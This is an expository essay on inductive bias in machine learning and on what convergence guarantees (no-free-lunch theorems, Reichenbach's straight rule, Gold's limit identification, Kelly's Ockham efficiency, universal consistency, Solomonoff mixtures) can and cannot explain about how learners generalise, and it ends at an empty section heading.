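# Why learning algorithms generalise as they do: inductive biases and what convergence guarantees explain

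## Why data alone never settle how to generalise

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm choose one generalisation over another that fits the training data equally well. Every learning algorithm has such a bias, because any finite set of examples is compatible with many answers about the cases outside it. In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past, and the same question applies to a program that learns from examples. Machine learning theory offers many guarantees that a learner will "converge", but the word has several meanings, and a guarantee of convergence in one of them can leave open what the learner will do with the data it actually has.

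### Learners and their errors

A learner, or learning algorithm, is a rule that takes training data and returns a predictor. The training data are a finite list of examples, each an input paired with a label. The predictor is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, including those not in the list. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. A learner trained on part of the collection must return a function that also classifies images it was not trained on.

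Training error, written $L_S(h)$ for a predictor $h$ and training data $S$, is the share of training examples that the predictor gets wrong. True error, $L_D(h)$, is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from $D$, the distribution that produces the data. Practitioners don't know $D$, so they estimate true error on examples held back from training. The definition also assumes that the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example, old or new, comes from the same fixed distribution and no draw affects another. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature in its own right.

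The generalisation gap is the difference between true error and training error. A predictor can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. For example, a classifier that mislabels half of the training images and half of all new ones has a gap of zero.

### Five labels out of eight

A yes-or-no function of three bits has eight possible inputs. Suppose the training data contain correct labels for five of them. The table shows those labels and three rules that a person might guess from them.

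| Input | Training label | First two bits both 1 | Majority of the bits | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three rules have zero training error, but any two of them disagree on two of the three remaining inputs. Of the $2^8 = 256$ functions of three bits, $2^3 = 8$ match the five labels, one for each way of filling in the missing rows. A sixth label would leave four functions, which would still split evenly between the two possible labels on each of the two remaining inputs.

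If we score a learner that returns the majority rule against each of the eight completions, it gets all three unseen inputs right in one completion, two right in three, one right in three, and none right in one. That is 12 correct answers over eight completions, an average of 1.5 out of 3. Each unseen input has output 0 in four completions and 1 in the other four, so either guess is right in half of them. Any other learner therefore has the same average, even one that finds the pattern in the data and predicts the opposite.

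In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) apply this count to bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. Once six of the eight kinds of bowl are labelled, there are four possible ways to label the other two. Whatever a learner predicts for those two, it gets both right under one labelling, only one right under two labellings, and neither right under the fourth.

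### The no-free-lunch theorem

The count works for any finite set of inputs and any training set that omits at least one of them. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the inputs outside its training set. This is the no-free-lunch theorem for yes-or-no classification. David Wolpert's 1996 paper *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* states that, for any two learners A and B, A does better on unseen inputs for as many targets as B does. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that the result holds when every mistake counts equally but not, for example, when the error is the squared difference between the guess and the true value. Under squared error, a guess in the middle of the range has a lower average error over all targets than a guess at either end, although its error is higher on the targets where the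 extreme guess is right.

The theorem's best-known consequence concerns cross-validation. In this standard practice, researchers hold back part of the data, train several candidate learners on the rest, and keep whichever does best on the held-back part. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps whichever does worst. Over all targets, it outperforms cross-validation as often as cross-validation outperforms it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, grants that hardly any scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but says that nobody has yet formalised the assumption that would rule it out.

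The theorem applies only to unseen inputs. Learners still differ in true error, which also counts inputs seen in training. If new cases come from all eight three-bit inputs with equal probability, a learner that remembers its five labels has an average true error of 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16, while one that always answers 0 averages 1/2. The difference comes entirely from remembering those labels. When there are as many possible inputs as there are possible photographs, new cases seldom repeat old ones, so the advantage nearly disappears.

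Averaging over all 256 functions with equal weight amounts to assuming that each input is labelled by the toss of a fair coin, and five tosses carry no information about three others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers a Bayesian statistician (one who starts with a prior probability for every hypothesis and updates it on the data) who tries to avoid bias by using a uniform prior over all functions. In the three-bit case, that statistician ends up assigning equal probability to each of the eight completions, and therefore even odds to the two labels on every unseen input. A frequentist, who tests hypotheses against the data without a prior, also introduces a bias by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order.

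Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore object to the claim that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". It holds on average in a world where nothing can be learned, and they see no reason to accept that the actual world is like that. Wolpert replies that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving things, not a claim about the world. He adds that knowing the world is not uniform gives no reason to prefer any particular learner, since wins and losses balance again when averaged over all possible distributions. This second point is a fair reply to anyone who argues only that the world is not uniform. But it does not restore the equivalence, because the new average weights all distributions equally, just as the old one weighted all functions equally, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald raise the same objection to it.

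A weaker version of the theorem needs no averaging. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In the usual textbook form, the training set covers at most half of the inputs, the first learner's expected true error exceeds 1/4, and the second learner's is zero. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the textbook theorem. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) treats problem distributions with limited Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The original theorem does not apply to them because it assumes a uniform distribution, which spreads too widely, but a modified theorem holds under a condition on the size of the training set.

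The weaker version is enough to show that every learner needs an inductive bias. It leaves open the empirical question of whether real data share enough structure for one bias to work almost everywhere. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) argues that they do.

### Restriction bias and preference bias

Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in 1980. Gordon and desJardins, who built on it in 1995, quote it as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances". Under this definition, researchers can measure a bias from a learner's behaviour without knowing its cause. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) defines a learner's inductive bias as the functions it tends to learn. The paper tests a large pretrained model by applying it to many small synthetic datasets and examining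 how it extrapolates from each.

In *Machine Learning*, an early survey of the field, Dietterich distinguished two forms of bias. A restriction bias rules out some functions. Suppose a learner considers only conjunctions, which are rules that require particular values for some of the bits and ignore the rest. Two of the eight completions in the table are conjunctions, "first two bits both 1" and "first bit", and both give 0 for the input 011, so the five labels now determine a sixth. But if the true function is the majority rule, the label for 011 is 1. Once the learner sees that label, none of its rules fit, and more data cannot help.

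A preference bias ranks the functions without excluding any. A learner that prefers functions that depend on fewer bits will return "first bit", the only completion that depends on just one. If the next example labels the input 100 as 0, the learner switches to "first two bits both 1". The majority rule ranks low, but the learner can still return it if later examples rule out the functions ranked above it.

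Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the same contrast with curves. Allowing only second-degree polynomials is a restriction. The alternative is to allow a high degree and minimise

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$, so that higher powers cost more. If the points lie on a straight line, the minimum is close to a straight line. If they do not, the higher terms come in as far as the data demand. Wilson fitted three target curves of varying complexity with a second-degree polynomial, a plain fifteenth-degree one and a penalised fifteenth-degree one. Over 100 repetitions the penalised version did as well as the others or better at every training-set size. Wilson concludes that restriction biases are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Three one-dimensional curves are slender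 support for so general a claim, but they do show that a learner can keep a very large set of functions available without overfitting, provided its ranking suits the target.

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) lists many sources of bias in a neural network: the architecture, the loss function, the activation functions, penalties on the weights, the artificial variation of training examples, and optimiser settings such as the learning rate. Transformers, the network design behind current language models, have biases too, and the paper attributes their success across text, images and audio to biases that happen to match those problems. Implicit bias is researchers' term for the part that comes from the optimiser without being written into the training objective.

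### Three meanings of convergence

Convergence to the truth means that a learner's answers approach the correct one as the data grow without limit. In the three-bit case, any learner that keeps the labels it has seen converges by the eighth distinct input, even the one that predicts against every pattern. Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf point out in their survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) that nearest-neighbour classification (copying the labels of the most similar training examples) and empirical risk minimisation (taking the predictor with the lowest training error in some chosen class) can both reach the lowest achievable true error in the limit. Many other methods can too, so a practitioner cannot use convergence in the limit to choose among them.

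Uniform convergence relates training error to true error. A class of predictors $H$ has this property if, for any tolerance $\epsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, there is a sample size $m$ such that, whatever the distribution $D$,

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^m}\big[\,|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } h \in H\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The bound covers every predictor in the class at once, so it covers whichever one the learner returns. It does not require the class to contain the true function, or even a good approximation to it. If every predictor in $H$ is wrong 40% of the time, their error rates on a large enough sample will all reliably be close to 40%.

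Optimiser convergence describes what happens as the number of training steps grows while the data stay fixed. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the training objective. A convergence theorem identifies the solution that these adjustments approach. A linear model with more weights than training examples generally has infinitely many perfect fits, and gradient descent started from zero converges to the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Since all these solutions fit the data perfectly, the preference for this one is an implicit bias of gradient descent.

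### Predicting a choice, explaining it and justifying it

A learner's short run is what it does after the finite data it actually has. A guarantee predicts a short-run generalisation if it rules out most of the rivals that fit the same data. It explains the generalisation if the property it describes is the reason the learner chose that generalisation.

A guarantee that the learner with five labels will be right once it has seen all eight labels is compatible with every completion, so it doesn't help us predict how the learner will label the three missing rows. Minimising training error does cause the learner to agree with the five labels, but all eight completions have zero training error, so this doesn't narrow them down either. Knowing that the learner returns a conjunction does help us predict, because it rules out six of the eight completions.

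Whether that last property also explains the choice depends on how the learner works. It does for a program that searches only through conjunctions. The learner that prefers fewer bits also returns a conjunction on these data, but for another reason. On different data, with the labels 0, 1, 1, 0 for the inputs 000, 010, 100 and 110, it returns "exactly one of the first two bits is 1", which is not a conjunction. One can therefore test whether a property explains a choice by finding data on which that property and the other candidate reasons would lead to different choices.

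Justifying a learner's choice of rule means giving grounds to believe the rule is correct. We can predict or explain the choice without doing that. Suppose the true rule is "the second bit and at least one of the others", which fits all five labels in the table. The learner that prefers fewer bits still returns "first bit". We can state exactly why it does so, but its rule is wrong on all three remaining inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly distinguish describing inductive method from justifying it. On their account, justification is relative to a model. Many standard algorithms take both data and a model supplied by the user, such as a class of predictors or a prior, and learning theory can show that such an algorithm does well relative to that model. The choice of model then depends on what the user knows about the problem.

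Neural networks can fit the same training data perfectly in many ways, so how they generalise depends largely on which of these fits the learning algorithm prefers. Theorists often describe this preference as one for simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that for linear models gradient descent provably selects the fit with the smallest weights, but they know of no theorem that connects small weights, or any other simplicity of an individual function, to low true error without a further assumption about the problem.

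## Guarantees of reaching the truth in the long run

Hume argued that neither logic nor the past success of induction can justify an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, illustrates this with an urn from which someone has drawn several black balls, all tasting of licorice. Logic does not guarantee that the other black balls taste the same, since somebody may have dropped a black marble into the urn. Defending the inference by saying that such inferences have usually worked is circular, because that defence also goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted all of this, but in books of 1938 and 1949 he offered a weaker defence, that if nature has regularities, induction will eventually find them.

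### The straight rule

Reichenbach thought that a main aim of science was to discover limiting relative frequencies. Suppose an experiment with two outcomes, 1 and 0, is repeated indefinitely. If the share of ones converges to a value, that value is their limiting relative frequency. In this setting, an inductive method is any function that takes the outcomes so far and returns a conjecture about the limit. Reichenbach's method, the straight rule, returns $k/n$ after $k$ ones in $n$ trials.

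His argument is that if the share of ones swings back and forth for ever, there is no limit and no method can find one. If there is a limit, the straight rule's conjectures converge to it, because each conjecture is the share observed so far. Salmon, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, acknowledges that the argument has not persuaded most other philosophers.

### Identification in the limit

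In 1967 E. Mark Gold applied a similar standard to learning languages. A language here is a set of strings. The learner receives strings from an unknown language one at a time, in an order that eventually includes every string in it, and guesses the language after each one. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. It need not be able to detect when it has reached that point. A class of languages is identifiable if a single learner can do this for every language in the class, whatever the order of the strings.

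A learner can identify every language $L_n = \{a, aa, \dots, a^n\}$, where $a^n$ is a run of $n$ letters, by guessing the smallest $L_n$ that contains every string it has seen. No learner can identify all of these languages and also $L_\infty$, which contains every run of $a$'s. If the learner sees only the string $a$, over and over, it must eventually guess $L_1$, because the language might be $L_1$. If it then sees $aa$ over and over, it must eventually guess $L_2$, and so on. Over the whole sequence the learner sees every string in $L_\infty$, but it changes its guess infinitely often. If a teacher also supplies strings that are not in the language, a learner can identify the larger class by guessing $L_\infty$ until the first such string arrives and then guessing the smallest $L_n$ as before.

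Some cognitive scientists concluded that children, who may get little or no information about what is not in their language, must be born with constraints on which languages they consider. Johnson (2004) notes that views differ on what Gold's theorem shows. The theorem does show that even success in the limit can require a restriction bias. But the restriction does not determine the early guesses. For example, a learner also identifies every $L_n$ if it guesses $L_{100}$ for its first hundred examples, whatever they are, and then starts guessing the smallest language that fits the examples.

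### The raven problem

Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* uses a simpler problem to distinguish two strengths of guarantee. An inquirer examines ravens one at a time and asks whether all ravens are black. She assumes that if a nonblack raven exists, she will eventually examine one. After each observation, she uses her method to choose whether to answer yes, answer no, or suspend judgment.

Write $M(w,m)$ for the answer that method $M$ gives after $m$ observations in a possible world $w$, and $T(w)$ for the true answer there. The two guarantees are

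$$\text{uniform:}\quad \exists n\ \forall w\ \forall m \ge n:\ M(w,m)=T(w),$$
$$\text{pointwise:}\quad \forall w\ \exists n\ \forall m \ge n:\ M(w,m)=T(w).$$

Under uniform convergence to the truth, one amount of data is enough in every world that the inquirer considers possible. Under pointwise convergence, the amount may differ from world to world, and she cannot tell in advance how much she will need. (The uniform convergence of training error to true error is a separate notion.)

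No method converges uniformly in the raven problem. For any $n$, the first $n$ observations are the same in a world where all ravens are black and a world where the first nonblack raven is number $n+1$. The inquirer's method therefore gives the same answer in both worlds after $n$ observations, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them. She can easily achieve pointwise convergence by answering yes until a nonblack raven turns up and no from then on. If the first nonblack raven is the millionth, her first 999,999 answers are wrong and all later ones are right. Uniform convergence was possible in the three-bit problem only because there are just eight distinct inputs to observe.

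In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2022) drops the assumption that a nonblack raven, if one exists, will eventually be observed. Even pointwise convergence is then impossible, because a world where all ravens are black and a world where the nonblack ones stay hidden produce the same data forever. A method that converges to the truth in one of these worlds fails in the other. The guarantee in the easier problem therefore depends on what the inquirer assumes the data will reveal.

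### What convergence permits in the short run

Rudolf Carnap objected in 1945 that a norm for the long run does not help people who need to know what to infer now. Salmon later pressed the same objection. Nielsen and Wofsey, in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence*, prove that a method can behave in any way in the short run and still converge. Given any finite list of data sequences $s_1,\dots,s_N$ and any numbers $r_1,\dots,r_N$ between 0 and 1, a method can return $r_i$ when the data are $s_i$ and follow the straight rule on all other data. An infinite run of trials passes through at most $N$ of the listed sequences. After the last of them the method agrees with the straight rule, so it converges whenever the straight rule does. For example, a method could conjecture 0.01 throughout the first million trials, even if every outcome were a 1, and still have Reichenbach's guarantee.

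Less contrived methods disagree too. Consider the formula

$$\frac{k+\alpha_1}{n+\alpha_1+\alpha_2}, \qquad \alpha_1,\alpha_2 \ge 0.$$

Setting both parameters to 0 gives the straight rule, and setting both to 1 gives Laplace's rule of succession. The parameters work like $\alpha_1$ imaginary ones and $\alpha_2$ imaginary zeros that the learner counts before the trials begin. The table shows three versions of the rule on data in which three quarters of the outcomes are ones.

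| Ones in trials | Straight rule | Laplace's rule | Both parameters 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.542 |
| 30 in 40 | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.667 |
| 300 in 400 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.738 |
| 3,000 in 4,000 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.749 |

All three converge because the imaginary trials make up an ever smaller share of the total. But after four trials they return 0.75, 0.67 and 0.54, and the last rule needs forty trials to reach the figure Laplace's rule gives after four. We can predict exactly which number a learner will return, and explain why it differs from the others, if we know its parameters, but not if we know only that it converges.

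Salmon, in *On Vindicating Induction*, tried to single out the straight rule by also requiring linguistic invariance, which means a conjecture must not depend on the words used to describe the evidence. Suppose three of four balls are red. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary ball to each category before calculating the proportion, so it gives 4/6 if we sort the balls into red and not red, but 4/7 if we sort them into red, blue and green. The straight rule gives 3/4 either way.

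However, the straight rule has a similar problem with a predicate that Nelson Goodman invented. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a time $t$, or if it is blue and not examined before $t$. If all the emeralds examined before $t$ are green, they are also all grue. The straight rule therefore projects a frequency of 1 for both predicates, although the two conflict about emeralds first examined after $t$. Salmon's solution restricts which predicates the rule may use. This restriction acts as an inductive bias because it favours green over grue when the data fit both.

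### Stability

Hilary Putnam's 1965 work suggested another reply, which is to demand more than convergence wherever more is achievable. Lin states one such demand, stability, which requires a method to keep the true answer once it has reached it.

In the easy raven problem, convergence and stability together exclude counterinduction, which here means answering no after seeing only black ravens. Suppose a method answers no after ten black ravens. If black ravens kept coming, the method would eventually have to switch to yes to converge. Suppose it switches after the fiftieth. If the fifty-first raven is white, the true answer was no all along, so the method violated stability by switching away from the true answer.

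The two demands don't determine when an inquirer should answer. An inquirer may answer yes after seeing one black raven, or suspend judgment until they have seen a million and then answer yes, and both methods are stable and convergent. Lin also relies on the premise that the best methods for any problem meet the highest standard achievable for that problem. This is a necessary condition for being among the best methods, so many methods may satisfy it.

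For the hard raven problem, Lin weakens the requirement. A method should converge to the truth in almost all worlds that make each answer true, in as large a set of worlds as possible, and stably. "Almost all" is meant topologically, with two worlds counted as close if it takes many observations to tell them apart. Lin proves that only methods that infer "all ravens are black" from black ravens can meet this standard. The inference is still wrong in worlds where nonblack ravens exist but are never observed, but in this topology those worlds are a negligible part of the worlds where not all ravens are black.

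### Fewest retractions

The philosopher Kevin Kelly and others have studied methods that minimise the worst-case number of retractions, or times an inquirer abandons an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* explains the idea with emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they switch from green to blue at some unknown point and stay blue. An inquirer who conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears retracts at most once. An inquirer who sees one green emerald and predicts a switch to blue at the third may have to retract twice. If the third emerald is green, she must drop her conjecture, and if green emeralds keep coming, she must eventually adopt "all green". A blue emerald may then force her to retract again.

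The count refers only to the sequences of observations she takes to be possible, so it is the same whether she describes the emeralds as green or as grue. For some other sets of possible sequences, the same reasoning favours "all grue" on a sample of green emeralds.

Kelly's Ockham efficiency theorem generalises the argument. Ockham's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, measure a theory's complexity by the effects it implies, where an effect may take arbitrarily long to show up but, once found, stays on record. For example, a slight curvature in the data rules out a linear law, and a further effect rules out a quadratic one. The theorem covers methods that converge and never contradict the data, on questions that meet certain conditions. It compares their worst-case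 number of further retractions at every stage of inquiry, separately for each level of complexity the truth might have. The efficient methods are exactly those that adopt no theory except the unique simplest one that fits, and keep it as long as it remains the simplest.

Curve fitting illustrates the main step of the proof. Suppose the data so far fit a straight line, but a scientist adopts a quadratic law. If the data continue to fit the line, she must eventually switch to the linear law, or she would fail to converge to it if it is true. If curvature then appears, she must return to the quadratic law, having retracted twice, while a colleague who began with the linear law has retracted once. If the true law is cubic, she retracts three times in the worst case and her colleague twice. Randomising reduces the worst-case loss in games such as rock-paper-scissors, but Kelly and Mayo-Wilson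 proved that choosing answers partly at random brings no such advantage here.

Oliver Schulte applied the standard to particle physics. His method adopts the conservation laws that allow every observed reaction and forbid as many unobserved ones as possible, and it is the only method that minimises retractions on this problem. On the available data, the laws it selects make the same predictions as those in the Standard Model.

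The standard rules out much more than convergence alone does, but it does not determine every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a complete prescription, which is too strong, because the theorem also lets a scientist withhold judgment and requires her to when two theories are tied for simplest. Choosing the simplest theory also does not lead to fewer retractions in every world. If the law is quadratic and curvature shows up at once, a scientist who guessed "quadratic" never retracts. The theorem also needs hypotheses that some finite body of data can conclusively establish. A million tails in a row do not logically rule out a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so statistical hypotheses need a different treatment.

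### Fitzpatrick's criticism

Some critics argue that avoiding retractions is only convenient and has no bearing on truth. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson reply that a method which reverses course needlessly has a weaker connection to the truth than one that takes the most direct route. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, is willing to count efficiency as an epistemic value but raises a different problem.

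People rely on scientific theories for predictions about the near future. Consider a rival to standard aerodynamics that agrees with it on every past flight but predicts that sound aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly's argument gives an engineer a reason to adopt the standard theory, since adopting the rival risks an extra retraction, but according to Fitzpatrick it gives passengers no reason to expect a safe flight. The number of times a scientist might have to change her mind on the way to the truth is unrelated to whether the current theory's next prediction will be correct.

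Fitzpatrick gives the best reply on Kelly's behalf, which is that nobody has anything better to offer. All attempts to show that simple theories are more probable have assumed something equivalent to that conclusion, such as a prior probability that favours simple worlds. With a prior that favours complex worlds, complex theories come out more probable instead. Fitzpatrick agrees that these attempts have failed, but insists that an account of scientific method must support some confidence in predictions, because so much of what people do depends on it.

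Kelly's side is right that, given the no-free-lunch theorem, confidence in a particular prediction has to come from some assumption about the world. But this concedes Fitzpatrick's point that the efficiency theorem cannot support confidence that the simplest theory will predict well, because the theorem is designed to avoid assuming that the world is simple.

### Speed

Avoiding retractions can conflict with finding the truth quickly. Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, considers a version of the emerald problem with only two possibilities: all emeralds are green, or they switch to blue at one known time, say, twenty years from now. A cautious inquirer waits until then and never retracts anything. An inquirer who conjectures "all green" from the start may have to retract once, but she never reaches the truth later than the cautious inquirer, and she reaches it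 twenty years earlier if all emeralds are green.

In 1994, Cory Juhl proposed a standard of speed for Reichenbach's problem. One method beats another on a given sequence of trials if, for some margin of error, it comes within that margin of the limit for good while the other is still outside. It is faster if it beats the other on some sequence and the other never beats it. A convergent method is speed-optimal if no convergent method is faster. Juhl proved that a convergent method is speed-optimal if it never lowers its conjecture after a 1 and never raises it after a 0. All three rules in the table meet this condition, so the speed standard gives no reason to prefer any one of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.54 over the others.

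Juhl left open whether speed-optimality constrains the short run at all. Nielsen and Wofsey proved that it does. The constraint is dynamic coherence, which requires that a method's current conjecture lie between the lowest and highest conjectures that it might make next. In symbols, if $\varphi(s)$ is the conjecture after data $s$, and $s0$ and $s1$ are the same data with one more outcome, then

$$\min\{\varphi(s0),\varphi(s1)\} \le \varphi(s) \le \max\{\varphi(s0),\varphi(s1)\}.$$

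Suppose a method follows the straight rule except that it returns 0.5 after two zeros. After a single zero it returns 0, yet its next conjecture will be 0.5 whichever digit comes next. A method that moved to 0.5 immediately would be faster. Nielsen and Wofsey's main theorem is that a finite set of conjectures belongs to some speed-optimal method if and only if it is dynamically coherent. They leave open whether every convergent and dynamically coherent method is speed-optimal.

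Nielsen and Wofsey take the theorem to answer the objection that long-run standards leave the short run unconstrained. It does answer the objection as stated, but the constraint is weak. Suppose a method spends the first million trials conjecturing the share of zeros, so that after three ones in four trials it returns 0.25. Every further 1 lowers its conjecture and every further 0 raises it, so the current conjecture always lies between the two possible next ones. By their theorem, some speed-optimal method agrees with it for those million trials. Their proof shows how to build one that, after the last of these trials, discards all the data so far and treats the millionth conjecture as the result of a single trial. Dynamic coherence therefore does not distinguish induction from counterinduction.

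It also restricts only which conjectures can go together, so it places no limit on any single one. For example, with $\alpha_1 = 10$ and $\alpha_2 = 990$, the formula in the table gives a speed-optimal rule that returns 13/1004, or about 0.013, after three ones in four trials.

### Universal consistency and slow rates

Even a good method can give a bad answer when a random sample happens to be unrepresentative, so statisticians ask for convergence in probability. A method is consistent if, with enough data, its answer is very probably very close to the truth. In classification, this means the learner's true error approaches the lowest error that any predictor could achieve on the distribution $D$. A universally consistent learner does this for every distribution, provided the data are i.i.d.

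Charles Stone proved in 1977 that universally consistent learners exist. One of them is a nearest-neighbour rule that takes a majority vote among the $k$ training examples most similar to the new case. As the number of training examples $n$ grows, $k$ must grow without limit, so that the vote averages out noise in the labels. But $k/n$ must shrink to zero, so that these examples come from an ever smaller neighbourhood of the new case.

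Copying the single nearest label may not reach the lowest possible error, even as the data grows. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the lowest possible error is 10%, but the copying rule's error approaches 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, because the rule makes a mistake whenever exactly one of the two labels, the copied one or the new one, is wrong.

Stone's conditions allow many choices of $k$. For example, $k$ can grow as the square root or the cube root of the number of examples, which gives 1,000 or 100 neighbours for a million examples. Both rules are universally consistent, but they can classify the same new case differently. A learner is also universally consistent if it ignores its first million examples, giving every case the same label, and only then starts to use nearest neighbours.

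Luc Devroye showed in 1982 that no learner has a guaranteed rate of convergence over all distributions. Part of the argument is the three-bit count on a larger scale. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, each with a fixed label set by a coin toss, and the learner gets 1,000 examples. The chance that a new input was not among them is $(1-10^{-6})^{1000}$, or about 0.999. On such an input, any learner is wrong half the time on average over all the ways of assigning labels. Its average true error is therefore at least 0.4995, and at least one assignment must give an error that high, even though every assignment has a perfect predictor. With enough possible inputs and the same 1,000 examples, this lower bound comes as close to 1/2 as one likes.

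This construction fixes the sample size first and then finds a bad distribution for it. Devroye's slow-rate theorem gives, for any learner, a single distribution that is bad at every sample size. For any sequence of error levels that starts no higher than 1/16 and falls to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which perfect prediction is possible but the learner's expected error at each sample size is at least the corresponding level. Universal consistency is therefore a pointwise guarantee, with distributions in place of possible worlds. For each distribution, some number of examples brings the expected error to within five percentage points of the best possible, but no single number is enough for every distribution. To guarantee a rate of convergence, theorists have to assume something about the distribution, for example that the probability of each label varies smoothly with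 the input.

Lin points out that none of the standards from the raven problem can be met in statistical problems, so the added demands must be weaker too. Konstantin Genin, for instance, requires that the chance of finding the truth never fall by much as the sample grows, and from this derives a version of Ockham's razor for testing statistical hypotheses. Requiring a Bayesian learner's beliefs to converge also limits which priors it may start from.

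### Norms for learners and causes of their choices

Most of these theorems concern how an inquirer ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares formal learning theory to the study of what Kant called hypothetical imperatives, which are instructions that apply only to people with a certain goal. For example, an inquirer who wants to reach the truth with as few retractions as possible should adopt no theory except the simplest one that fits.

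Such a norm can also explain what a learner does, if someone built the learner to follow it. A program that runs Schulte's method favours restrictive conservation laws because it is programmed to. Engineers did not design gradient descent to be stable, to avoid retractions or to be speed-optimal. These standards also apply to a series of answers as data accumulate, whereas an ordinary training run takes one fixed dataset and returns one predictor. An experimenter could train the same network on larger and larger samples and count how often its answers changed. A low count would describe the network's behaviour, but it could not cause any particular answer, because each run uses only its own data and has no record of other runs' answers.

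Even a proof that a particular way of training networks is universally consistent would not explain why a trained network labels a new image as it does. Nearest-neighbour voting is also universally consistent, and it could label the same image differently. To explain the network's label, we have to identify something in the network or its training that affects the answer, as the two parameters do in the frequency example.

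## Predictors that weigh every computable hypothesis

A Bayesian mixture starts with a list of hypotheses, each given a weight before any data arrive, and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. The initial weights are its inductive bias. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed, in effect, to include every hypothesis that a computer can express. Some advocates regard the resulting predictor as a solution to the problem of induction, and several researchers have used the theory to think about why neural networks generalise.

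### How a mixture predicts

The data are bits that arrive one at a time, and the learner must state a probability for the next one. Each hypothesis $\mu_i$ assigns a probability $\mu_i(x)$ to every finite sequence $x$. For example, "fair coin" assigns $2^{-n}$ to each sequence of $n$ bits, while "always 1" assigns 1 to any run of ones and 0 to every other sequence. The list may be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning that we can number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each hypothesis has a prior weight $w(i)$ greater than zero, and the weights sum to at most 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines the mixture and its prediction for the next bit $b$ as

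$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x), \qquad \xi(b \mid x) = \frac{\xi(xb)}{\xi(x)} .$$

The learner can get the same predictions by updating the weights after every bit. It multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to the bit that arrived, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose "fair coin" and "always 1" start with a weight of 1/2 each. After a single 1, the products are 1/4 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. After three ones, the weights are 1/9 and 8/9, and the learner predicts another 1 with probability 1/9 × 1/2 + 8/9 = 17/18. If a 0 arrives instead, the weight of "always 1" falls to zero and stays there.

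### Convergence and the regret bound

If a hypothesis on the list generates the data, the mixture's predictions approach that hypothesis's predictions with probability 1, by a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The data need not be i.i.d., since a hypothesis can make each bit depend on all the earlier ones.

Another guarantee holds even if every hypothesis on the list is false. The log loss of a prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the bit that arrived. That is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty, 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, and about 3.3 bits for a probability of 1/10. Adding these losses over a sequence multiplies the probabilities inside the logarithm, so the mixture's total loss is $-\log_2 \xi(x)$ and that of hypothesis $i$ is $-\log_2 \mu_i(x)$. The sum that defines $\xi(x)$ includes the term $w(i)\mu_i(x)$ and has no negative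 terms. Therefore

$$\xi(x) \ge w(i)\,\mu_i(x),$$
$$-\log_2 \xi(x) - \big(-\log_2 \mu_i(x)\big) \le -\log_2 w(i).$$

The difference on the left is the mixture's regret, or extra loss, relative to hypothesis $i$. If the hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,024, the regret never exceeds ten bits, however long the sequence is. But the bound limits only the total, so a learner could incur nearly all ten bits in one step by giving a probability of 0.1% to what happens next.

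### After a hundred ones

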